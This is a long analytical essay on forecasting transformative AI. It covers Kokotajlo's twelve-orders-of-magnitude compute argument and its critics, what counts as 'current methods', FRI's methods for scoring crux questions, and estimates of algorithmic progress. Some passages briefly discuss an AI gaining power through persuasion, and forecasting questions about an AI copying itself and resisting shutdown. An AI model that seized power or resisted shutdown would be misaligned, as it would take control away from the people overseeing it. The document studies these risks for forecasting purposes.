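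To show how much the answer matters, Kokotajlo works out how Cotra's forecast would change if someone agreed with her about everything else but answered 80% instead of 50%. Thirty percentage points of probability must move from above 10^35 FLOP to below it. If they are spread in proportion to the probability already there, every probability below 10^35 FLOP is multiplied by 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. The new median is the amount of compute at which the old cumulative probability was 50 ÷ 1.6, or about 31%. In Cotra's original forecast, developers reach that amount shortly after 2040 and the old median shortly after 2050, so the median moves about ten years earlier.

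An answer of 90% multiplies the probabilities by 1.8 and puts the median at the old 28% point, which is a little earlier still. Kokotajlo also thinks the method is conservative, because it puts a lot of probability just below 10^35 and very little just above it. A more reasonable distribution would taper off before that point, shifting more of the probability to lower amounts of compute and earlier dates.

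These dates assume Cotra's original growth rates. With the faster growth seen in later data, both medians come sooner and the gap between them shrinks. Kokotajlo left out his smaller disagreements with her report because they hardly changed the result. For example, he found that assuming the price of compute would keep falling at its historical rate moved her median only to about 2045. But the compute requirement was not the only large crux in 2021. On the simple calculation in the previous section, correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress shortens the timeline by about nine years, nearly as much as the change from 50% to 80%.

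### Whether the examples support the answer

Kokotajlo calls the scenario an intuition pump, a story that helps people notice what they already believe. He does not claim to have shown that any of the five projects would work. One reviewer on LessWrong thought the general idea was valuable because starting with the compute avoids a mistake forecasters can make. They usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it needs, and they can miss easier ways to use the same compute, or better things to build with it.

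The same reviewer found the examples much less convincing, because they describe each project's inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. Skunkworks amounts to the claim that more compute would be useful for engineering simulations. Amp(GPT-7) runs its search for 50,000 generations, but it is hard to know if that is a lot without knowing roughly what each generation achieves. The reviewer estimated that someone could already have run a small version with GPT-3's training budget, using about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls each. Nobody seemed to think it was worth doing, and Kokotajlo's scenario does not explain why a larger version would be.

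Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said he could have argued from scaling laws, and from the way Amp(GPT-7) combines the strengths of neural networks with those of ordinary software, but the post was already long. He was also uneasy about publishing designs for a dangerous system, which was one reason he wrote about twelve orders of magnitude. He thought he could have made much the same argument with six, though not with three. He hoped critics would explain why particular designs would fail.

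A commenter did this for OmegaStar under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, by Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021). Winning a video game takes perhaps thousands of actions, while taking over a country might take billions, in a world with far more to see and keep track of. Multiplying OmegaStar's training compute to allow for both differences gives a requirement close to Cotra's. This is the same horizon-length problem she raised. Kokotajlo answered that a system that had learned thousands of short games would gain much of the ability to plan over longer periods without separate training. He also said it would not need to control robots or plan that far ahead, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do.

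The two of them were discussing an AI takeover, which has different requirements from transforming the economy. An AI could perhaps gain power through persuasion alone, but automating most jobs or most of science requires more than that. Kokotajlo's case therefore depends more on transfer from short tasks to long ones when applied to transformative AI than when applied to takeover. The OmegaStar example assumes this transfer but doesn't demonstrate it.

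After these discussions, Kokotajlo listed the ways in which a trillion times more compute might not be enough, and put rough numbers on them.

- The scaling laws might break. He gave a 20% chance that they would level off within the next six orders of magnitude, and an 80% chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail if they did. Because projects that don't depend on scaling laws might still succeed, he thought this alone would lower his answer only to about 95%.
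- Cotra's horizon-length framework might be right, so that even this much compute would produce impressive chatbots but nothing that could do long tasks. He gave this about 10%, which brought his answer to 85%.
- Something he had not thought of might go wrong. He gave this 5%, which brought his answer to 80%.

Some people told him that things usually turn out harder than they look, so he also considered adjusting for that bias. He decided not to, because he thought the biases towards respectable and unsurprising forecasts were stronger. He gave very little weight to the views of economists and academic AI researchers. His final estimate was 80%, down from 90%, but he was more confident than before that he was basically right.

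The first of those numbers depends a lot on the backup projects. Kokotajlo gave about a 15% chance that the projects that rely on scaling would fail, and a 30% chance that all the others would then fail too, so the chance that every project fails is only 4.5%. But he said he could fairly easily be persuaded to raise the 15% to 40%, and he later conceded that Neuromorph and Skunkworks add only a little to his total. If the first figure is 40% and the backups have an 80% chance of failing, the chance that every project fails is 32%, and the worry about scaling laws alone lowers his answer to 68%.

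### What twelve orders of magnitude imply about six

Shimi, Collman and Perret found the scenarios worrying and agreed that they should move some probability to lower amounts of compute. Their main criticism was that Kokotajlo seemed to assume, without defending it, that developers would soon get a trillion times more compute. Getting that much would require several hardware breakthroughs, and bandwidth has grown much more slowly than processing speed. They wrote that some readers might reasonably move to longer timelines if the best scenarios for transformative AI need compute that nobody will have for decades.

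Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect anything close to twelve more orders of magnitude of compute soon. He argued that if twelve would very probably be enough, then six are more likely to be enough than one would otherwise think, and six might be achievable. One reviewer was not persuaded. He said that learning how to make something with 10^12 dollars gives no reason to think it can be done with 10^6.

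In response, Kokotajlo compared the problem to guessing how much steel a bridge will need. Someone who knows little about bridges might consider anything from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they can rule out the largest amounts. They should spread the probability they had given those amounts over the whole remaining range, rather than putting it all just below the new limit, so even the smallest amounts become more likely.

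Another commenter used two coins to show that this is not always right. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and spreading its 25% in proportion would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%. But the second coin is independent of the first, so the chance of a 1 is still 50%, and the whole 25% should go to a score of 2. Similarly, the chance that six orders of magnitude are enough might depend on some lucky discovery, and Kokotajlo's five projects are no evidence of how likely that discovery is.

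Kokotajlo agreed that such cases exist but did not think this was one of them. He argued that most of the reasons to think twelve orders of magnitude would be enough apply almost as well to eleven or ten, so probability should shift to lower values from the top of the range as well as from above it. He also argued that someone who gives an 80% chance that twelve or fewer would be enough, but only 20% for six or fewer, must put 60% on the range from seven to twelve. Their distribution would then have to rise steeply towards twelve and fall steeply after it, and he thought nobody knows enough about AI to justify that. He added that even this person's estimates imply about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter still expected the probability of six or fewer to rise less than proportionally, and neither of them could say by how much.

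The disagreement affects the chance of very short timelines more than it affects the median. Suppose someone assigns a 20% chance that six more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough and a 50% chance that twelve would, then raises the second figure to 80%. If the first figure rises in proportion, it becomes 32%. If all the added probability goes to the range between six and twelve, the first figure stays at 20%. With the probability spread evenly within each range, the median falls from 12 orders of magnitude to about 8.3 in the first case and 9 in the second. Kokotajlo's conversion of 80% into an earlier median therefore holds up fairly well on either view. Concluding that there is a high chance of transformative AI within ten years requires separate evidence about what smaller increases in compute can do.

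### The exchange with Carlsmith

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a report on the risk from power-seeking AI, pressed Kokotajlo on this evidence. He published their discussion in *Reviews of Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk*, a collection of responses to his report. They were discussing how likely developers were to build APS systems by 2030. Carlsmith uses this term for systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand how they might gain power. In his review, Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who gives twelve orders of magnitude more compute at least an 80% chance of being enough should give six at least a 40% chance.

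Carlsmith thought the scenarios worked partly by making a trillion sound like a lot, and that people could have told similar stories about earlier periods. Kokotajlo said he had wanted to illustrate a trillion because the number did not feel like anything to him. In his real argument, he extended the scaling trends to systems like OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) and expected new abilities to appear along the way, as they had when the GPT models grew. Nobody had such trends to extend in 2010. Training compute was also growing by only one or two orders of magnitude a decade then, while he expected five or six in the 2020s. So even someone in 2010 who believed that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough would not have expected AI soon. He accepted that Carlsmith's objection does count against Neuromorph and Skunkworks, because people could have proposed them in earlier decades.

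They also discussed whether Crystal Nights could start from OmegaStar. Kokotajlo suspected that a breeding programme could make chimpanzees as intelligent as humans using fewer than a trillion animals, and that OmegaStar would be at least as clever as a chimpanzee. Carlsmith replied that a huge part of the work is already done if the programme starts from a chimpanzee's intelligence. Seeming cleverer than a chimpanzee in conversation is also a poor test, since chimpanzees cannot talk and GPT-3 might pass it. Kokotajlo agreed that it might be easy to reach human-level intelligence from a chimpanzee but not from GPT-3 or OmegaStar.

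Carlsmith pointed to DeepMind's finding that increasing the size of its Gopher language model helped less with mathematics, logic and common sense than with other tasks. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, but partly through training methods that came after 2020, so their progress does not show what scale alone would have done. The two agreed that the GPT trends would probably continue for at least the next few orders of magnitude. They disagreed about what that would produce, because a system could predict text as well as a person and excel at multiple-choice tests without being able to plan and act in the world.

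Carlsmith and Kokotajlo ended up closer than they had started. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough and 25% that six would, which implied about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030. Kokotajlo put that chance at 50%. Carlsmith accepted that someone who gave 80% to twelve orders of magnitude should also give a substantial probability to six, but because his own total was lower, he could give less to six without a sudden peak in his distribution. Kokotajlo thought the gap between 20% and 50% hardly mattered for practical decisions, while Carlsmith thought it might well matter. It matters at least for timelines, since 50% by 2030 is a short timeline on any definition, while 20% leaves most of the probability for later.

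### Whether the scenario keeps algorithms fixed

Kokotajlo uses his question about the fairy to ask how much compute a transformative model would need with the ideas of 2020, but the two questions differ because the fairy arrives in 2016, which gives researchers five years to work with the extra compute before the deadline. A student with a laptop can run experiments that no company could afford in reality, and some of those experiments will lead to better methods. If these methods were a hundred times more efficient than the real ones of 2020, developers in the scenario could do as much as developers with 10^37 FLOP and the real ideas of 2020. A person could therefore answer 90% for the fairy's world and give a lower figure for Cotra's requirement.

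Crystal Nights goes further, because it aims to discover a kind of mind that nobody has designed. One commenter suggested adding a project that uses the compute to search for better learning algorithms and network designs. The commenter thought this might be a better use than training bigger networks, and might work even if today's networks were a dead end. In both projects, the only idea developers need from 2020 is how to run a very large search, which they use to find the other ideas.

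So someone can believe that deep learning lacks an essential idea and still agree with Kokotajlo, if they expect 10^35 FLOP to be enough to find it by brute force. That would not give them short timelines, because Crystal Nights must already use a million times less compute than evolution to fit into 10^35 FLOP, and Kokotajlo admitted that his own figures suggest it would fail with only six extra orders of magnitude of compute. Anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years because of this argument needs something like OmegaStar or Amp(GPT-7) to work with far less compute than the fairy provides.

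## What counts as current machine learning, and how to state the question so that it can be settled

Kokotajlo's question specifies an exact amount of compute, but readers have to decide what counts as one of 2020's ideas. The broader claim that current methods are enough is even less definite, because "current" methods change every year. Two people can expect the same events and still answer differently, because one counts a new training technique as part of current methods and the other counts it as the missing invention.

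### Four meanings of "current methods"

People use the phrase in at least four ways, which run roughly from narrow to broad:

- The exact training recipe of a given year, including the network design, the kind of data and the ratio of text to parameters. Developers change only the scale.
- The ideas of that year with ordinary engineering. Developers may tune and combine known techniques, but may not use anything that took a later discovery.
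- Large language models with whatever developers add to them. The core is still a network that learned to predict text.
- Deep learning of any kind, meaning any large neural network that learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce an error.

Several changes since 2020 show how much it matters whether "current machine learning" means the exact recipe of 2020 or the ideas behind it. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, while the new recipe used about twenty. The narrower definition excludes this correction, but the broader one easily includes it, because it came from more careful experiments on the same kind of network.

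Training from human feedback also fits. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The original GPT-3 was not trained this way, but researchers had published the method in 2017.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is harder to classify. The model makes many attempts at mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. AlphaStar learned from wins and losses in 2019, so the main parts of the method existed by then. But nobody knew in 2020 that this would turn a language model into a good reasoner, and developers took several more years to get it working at large scale. One could reasonably call that either engineering or a discovery.

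The same doubt applies to long reasoning, where a model writes out pages of working before it answers. Asking earlier models to think step by step helped somewhat but unreliably, and training models on tasks whose results can be checked made this reasoning work much better.

Tool-using agents raise a different problem. A program passes the model's output to a search engine or a code interpreter and returns the results to the model, and the network need not change. Kokotajlo's Amp(GPT-7) already worked partly this way. But developers now also train models to use tools, which goes beyond GPT-3's recipe.

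The table applies the four meanings with 2020 as the base year. Its last row describes an imagined system, added because all the real examples are language models.

| Change | Exact recipe | Ideas plus engineering | Language models with additions | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text per parameter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
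| Long reasoning before answering | No | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Tool-using agents | Only if the network is unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A network trained only on video and robot movements | No | Disputable | No | Yes |

The same person can therefore answer yes under one meaning and no under another. Someone might think that GPT-3's recipe would never produce more than a fluent text predictor, however much compute went into it, and still expect language models with reinforcement learning and tools to transform society by 2035. A researcher who expects language models to stall and some other kind of neural network to succeed would answer no under the third meaning and yes under the fourth.

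The answer also depends on which year's methods count as current. Suppose someone said in 2021 that current methods were not enough because models could not work through a problem before answering. In 2026 the same person might say that current methods are enough, without having changed their mind.

This also blurs the three camps that Sarma and colleagues describe. A forecaster who expects one more advance about as large as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could call it either an incremental improvement or a missing innovation, and would land in a different camp depending on the label. The two camps' predicted dates are roughly a decade apart.

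The third meaning needs a limit on "whatever developers add". An agent built around a language model can write and run programs, so in principle it could carry out a very different learning algorithm, perhaps at an absurdly high but affordable cost. If that counts, almost no future system could be evidence against the claim. One possible limit is to count a system only if it would lose most of its ability if its developers swapped in a much weaker language model.

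A language model might also not be capable enough to transform society itself, but good enough to help invent a better design within a year or two. Language models would then have led to transformative AI, though the transformative system would have a different design. A forecast of dates depends on whether language models can lead to transformative AI, but people who say that they "won't scale to AGI" often mean only that the final system will be different.

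The right meaning depends on how someone plans to use the answer. Cotra's model requires the second meaning because it treats later discoveries separately, as algorithmic progress. Anyone who assumes the inventions of 2026 when answering, then uses that answer in her model, counts those inventions twice, once in a lower compute requirement and again in the yearly gain in efficiency. The third or fourth meaning, with a date attached, is more useful for deciding whether a missing invention could delay transformative AI.

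### What makes a question a good crux

A precise question can still be useless for resolving a disagreement. A good crux is a question whose answer would change both people's forecasts, can be observed, and is available before the event they are trying to forecast. Whether transformative AI has arrived by 2035 would settle a disagreement about 2035, but only once the forecast no longer mattered. People might change their forecasts a great deal if they knew whether current methods are enough in principle, but nobody can observe the answer to that question.

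Suppose that two forecasters, A and B, have agreed on what "current methods" means and give these probabilities:

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| Transformative AI by 2035 if they are enough | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| Transformative AI by 2035 if they are not | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| Transformative AI by 2035, overall | 70% | 22% | 48 |

The last row follows from the others. A's total is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, and B's is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. Almost all of this 48-point disagreement about 2035 comes from their disagreement about methods. If they learned that current methods are enough, A would rise to 75% and B to 70%, leaving a gap of 5 points. If they learned the opposite, A would fall to 25% and B to 10%.

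Now suppose B doubts that developers will get the necessary compute in time, and so gives transformative AI by 2035 only a 25% chance even if current methods are enough. B's total falls to 13%, and the gap between A and B grows to 57 points. Learning that current methods are enough would leave A at 75% and B at 25%, still 50 points apart. Learning that they are not enough would still lower A's estimate a lot, but neither answer would move B's by more than 12 points, so the question is now a crux only for A.

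They would do better to discuss compute. B could reach 25% by assigning a one-in-four chance that developers will have enough compute by 2035, with a 70% chance of transformative AI if they do and 10% if they don't. Persuading B about both the methods and the compute would bring B's estimate back to 70%. An argument about algorithms alone would barely change B's estimate, and the two of them might not see why.

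### Scoring questions by how far they move people

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the XPT tournament, has developed scores based on these ideas. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) uses one score for how much a single forecaster would learn from the answer to a question, and another for how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two forecasters.

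They call the first the *value of information*. Let U be the outcome that people ultimately care about and C a possible crux. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability the forecaster would give to U after learning that C happened. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities q and p,

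D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A question scores well if the forecaster is unsure of the answer and would change their forecast of U a lot on hearing it, so a question about a shocking event that is almost certain not to happen scores badly. Rosenberg and colleagues then divide by the highest score any question could get from that forecaster, which is the value of learning whether U will happen. Otherwise, a forecaster already close to 0% would give every question a low score.

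In the study's example, Alice gives U a 20% chance and C a 35% chance. She would raise her estimate of U to 28% if C happened and lower it to 15.7% if C didn't. The question of whether C will happen scores about 2% of the maximum, which was typical of the best questions in the study for people worried about AI. By the same formula, the question about current methods scores about 8% of the maximum for A and 27% for B in the original example.

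The second score, the *value of discrimination*, is the two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. A and B disagree about how likely each answer is, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A's odds that current methods are enough are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4, so the compromise is √(9 × 0.25), or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Measured in percentage points, the expected gap is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, down from 48. With the version of B who doubts the compute, it falls only from 57 to 36. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead of in points, but the idea is the same. A negative score means the answer would probably increase the disagreement.

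They tested the method in the spring of 2023 on 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, with a median probability of 0.1%, and eleven were worried specialists with a median of 25%. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. At the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and several of the people who had changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to the discussion.

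The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The two sides expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Six questions had no value for the median person on either side, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030.

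A question can be a crux for only one side. Whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 was the most informative question in the study for the worried group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but it scored 0.02% for the sceptics.

These scores concern catastrophe, so they don't show which questions would work best for timelines. But whether the study's two groups had similar timelines depended almost entirely on which event they were asked about. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

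The results give little hope that a few well-chosen questions will settle such arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that this is because people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them together. If they had one, they would already disagree less. That seems too strong. A and B are 48 points apart, and one question would bring them close together whichever way it came out, because they disagree even more about that question than about 2035. But they can't observe the answer. The study aimed to find questions that someone could settle by 2030, which is much harder.

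People may also imagine different things in response to the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might picture a harmless incident that technically fits the wording. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes a related criticism of the study, that people who disagree often use different concepts to describe the world. Someone who thinks about progress in terms of loss and compute and someone who thinks about whether a machine really understands anything may have no shared question to put numbers on.

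Better ways of writing questions can help somewhat. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from their answers. Eight skilled forecasters then rated a selection of these against popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That figure is rough, because the sample was only eight people and they made many of their estimates in under a minute.

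The question writers checked how a question could come out "yes" without the event they had in mind, or "no" despite it. They also changed thresholds that made one answer nearly certain, since people rarely learn anything from such a question. For one vague idea, they named a judge. That question comes out "yes" if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that an APS system exists, and a panel of experts serves as a backup. This avoids a long definition that developers might meet on a technicality, but everyone has to trust Carlsmith's judgement. A question about whether "language models" were enough could use a judge in the same way.

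### Bets, dated tests and compute thresholds

To bet publicly, people must agree on wording, a deadline and a judge. If A and B bet on transformative AI by 2035, A could buy a contract from B for $46 that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by then. A values the contract at $70 and B values it at $22, so each expects to gain $24. But if A wins, money might be worth much less to A in a transformed economy. B could instead pay A now and get a larger sum back in 2035 if transformative AI hasn't arrived, provided B trusts A to pay.

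Even a fair bet gives only modest evidence about who is the better forecaster. Suppose A gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, B gives it 22%, and an onlooker trusts them equally at the start. If it arrives by then, the onlooker should put 70 ÷ (70 + 22), or 76%, on A's model of the world, and if it does not, they should put 72% on B's. The result would also not show whether current methods were responsible.

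Bets on narrower events settle sooner but may matter less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether, by 2029, a machine will pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. McCaslin and colleagues found that the bet's question scored only 0.27% of the maximum as a guide to whether AI will cause human extinction, though it was still the second most informative of the ten popular questions they tested. It might be a better guide to timelines, but a machine can hold a convincing conversation without being able to run a laboratory or a business.

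Dated capability tests have a similar limitation. If a language model does a task by a given date, language models were enough for that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the method might be wrong, or the developers might have used too little compute or not tried. The test is also useful only if people predict different results. In FRI's study, the worried group gave a 65% chance that a milestone in AI coding would arrive by 2030 and the sceptics gave 70%, so the result will hardly show which group understands AI better.

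Sceptics also find it hard to say in advance what would impress them. In an online discussion, one suggested training a language model on text that never mentions angular momentum, then testing whether it could learn to answer questions about the concept from a few examples. The sceptic later decided that the test was badly specified, because it was unclear how much related mathematics the experimenters would also have to remove, and because the concept had grown out of many smaller ideas over a long time. The sceptic also conceded that a somewhat better model might well pass without showing the ability it was meant to measure, which was forming new concepts. Finding these problems before anyone spent money on the experiment was still useful, because a pass would probably have started an argument about what it meant.

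A compute threshold avoids asking about particular abilities, and it is easier to agree on the number of FLOP in a training run than on what counts as understanding. Kokotajlo's 10^35 FLOP is useful for comparing opinions, but nobody will train a model with that much compute soon. Somebody may train a model at the lower threshold of 10^29 FLOP, which is close to the limit that Crox thought electricity would place on the largest training run in 2030.

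However, a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would also benefit from ten years of better algorithms, so if it produced a transformative system, that would not show that 10^29 FLOP was enough with the ideas of 2020. If the run failed, someone who expected transformative AI to need 10^31 FLOP would have little reason to change their mind. Some people also think that no argument could make them confident either way before developers try a run that large. They may get an answer only shortly before transformative AI arrives, or at the same time.

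A better question combines a threshold with a test. A and B could first ask whether any developer will train a system with at least 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If one does, and the core of the system is a network that learned to predict text, they could ask a named panel whether the system can do a month of a research engineer's work unaided, at no more than the engineer's cost. If no such run takes place, that supports doubts about compute but provides little evidence about methods. If the system passes, B should become more confident that language models are enough, and if it fails, A should become less confident of this. McCaslin and colleagues think most of the very best questions probably combine conditions like this, although every added condition makes a "yes" less likely and can make the question less informative.

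A and B would still have to write down beforehand how much each result would change their views. Otherwise A can dismiss a failure by saying that the next factor of ten will be enough, and B can dismiss a pass by saying that a month of engineering was never the hard part.

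## In what sense better algorithms are needed

People who agree on what counts as a current method can still mean different things when they say that AI needs a better one:

- Better algorithms would make transformative AI cheaper. The old method would get there too, but only with more compute than anyone can afford for a long time.
- Better algorithms would remove an obstacle to scaling. The old method would get there if developers could run it at a larger size, but they lack the data or the memory, or training breaks down.
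- Better algorithms would supply a missing ability, which the old method would not gain from any amount of compute.

Only the claim about a missing ability contradicts the view that current methods are enough. Someone can answer 90% to Kokotajlo's question and still think that nobody will build transformative AI without better algorithms, because nobody will have enough compute to perform 10^35 FLOP.

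Obstacles to scaling can delay transformative AI as much as a missing ability could. The obstacle forecasters discuss most is a shortage of data. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on LessWrong, projects a 2028 model that would take about 2 × 10^28 FLOP to train and need 4.5 times as much data as its developers would have. The shortage would probably reduce the benefit of the extra compute, though nobody knows by how much.

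*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes shortages in the quantity, quality and coverage of training data. Developers have plenty of computer code, for example, but few records of how a good researcher decides what to work on. A gap in coverage can look like a limit of current methods, because a larger training run on the same data will not fill it. But developers may be able to fill it by collecting the right data, without a new method.

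Memory is another obstacle. The original 2017 Transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but long texts needed so much memory that the chips were idle nearly all the time. Steven Byrnes describes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how researchers got around this from 2019 onwards by changing how the network stores what it has read. He thinks these changes were very important but could not find a way to quantify their importance.

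Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that research on model design contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. Larger runs tend to fail in new ways. The adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, or the chips can run out of memory. Much of the research went into preventing these failures so that developers could use more compute.

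Kokotajlo's fairy removes the memory obstacle but supplies no data, and his Amp(GPT-7) needs 10^17 tokens. Anyone who doubts that developers could find that much data may answer his question with a lower probability without thinking that the method itself lacks anything.

### Savings that grow with scale

The compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a better algorithm saves. Earlier sections treated it as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) defines it as a function of compute. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C).

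The gain may depend on how much compute the old method uses. Suppose both methods follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss L₀ but different constants:

old method: L = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

new method: L = L₀ + b · C^(−β)

Giving the new method C/f(C) and setting the two losses equal leads to

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is zero, and the gain is the same on a laptop as in a data centre. If β is larger than α, the new method improves faster as compute grows, so the gain grows too. Researchers call such a gain scale-dependent.

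Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the Transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that the Transformer replaced. They trained both at many sizes and fitted exponents of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The exponent on C is then 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

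The LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to cut the removable part of its loss from 3.4 to 2.5, and that increase should multiply the gain by about 3.6. The reported gains at those two levels are 7.9 and 29, a ratio of about 3.7.

The compute-equivalent gain also cannot measure a missing ability, because it is defined as how much less compute the new method needs to match a level of performance the old method has reached. If the old method levels off, it never reaches higher levels with any amount of compute, and the gain is undefined there. Many large gains are therefore no evidence that the old method lacked anything essential. To show that it did, researchers would need to see it stop improving as they gave it more compute.

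The LSTM's loss did not level off in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the irreducible loss separately for each kind of network and got about 1.9 every time. This is weak evidence that even the Transformer only reduced the compute needed to predict text, because the networks were tiny and their losses were still well above 1.9. It also covers only text prediction, and an LSTM that predicted text as well as GPT-3 might still be worse at something else.

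### How much compute algorithms have saved

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper behind the figure of roughly threefold progress a year, Anson Ho and others fitted a statistical model to the results of hundreds of published language models. They estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They did not retrain any of the old models, and they assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date.

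That assumption is plainly false, as Ho himself wrote in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill had pointed out that the assumption could make the estimated rate of progress much too high or too low, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Later estimates mostly use more recent models and are often higher. A 2025 paper that Ho worked on estimates progress by a factor of 6, 10 or 20 a year, depending on the method, each with a very wide range. Another 2025 estimate is a factor of 3. Ho's best guess, including improvements to training after the model has learned to predict text, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He considers the evidence poor, but is somewhat reassured that different methods all show progress by a factor of several a year.

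Ho also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute.

Efficiency gains of 10 times a year are hard to reconcile with the changes researchers made. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho's explanations are that a few inventions may save more compute as training runs get larger, and that much of the progress may come from better data.

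Gundlach and colleagues tested the first explanation with ablations. They took a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. No single ablation doubled the compute needed. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the change from the LSTM, gives a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was only 7.9 times. This could happen if several improvements fix the same weakness, so that each one added leaves less for the next to fix.

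They then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. The total was still about 76, nearly 300 times less than Ho's 22,000.

Scale-dependent gains could account for most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues extend their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at this scale, changing from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the ratio of text to parameters in 2022 cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together cut it by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes account for 88% of it.

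This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network tested had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. The result also depends heavily on the small difference between two exponents. If that difference were a quarter smaller than measured, the total would fall to 485, and if it were a quarter larger, the total would rise to nearly 36,000, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the experiment. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

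It is also uncertain which gains are constant and which grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

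If most of the savings do come from scaling up a few inventions, forecasters cannot treat compute and algorithms as two independent sources of growth. The earlier calculation that algorithms alone could close the gap to 10^35 FLOP in less than three years assumed that they would keep improving threefold a year after physical compute stopped growing. On this account they would improve more slowly, unless researchers found new inventions that work at a fixed scale. (The same point matters for whether AI systems could speed up research without more hardware.)

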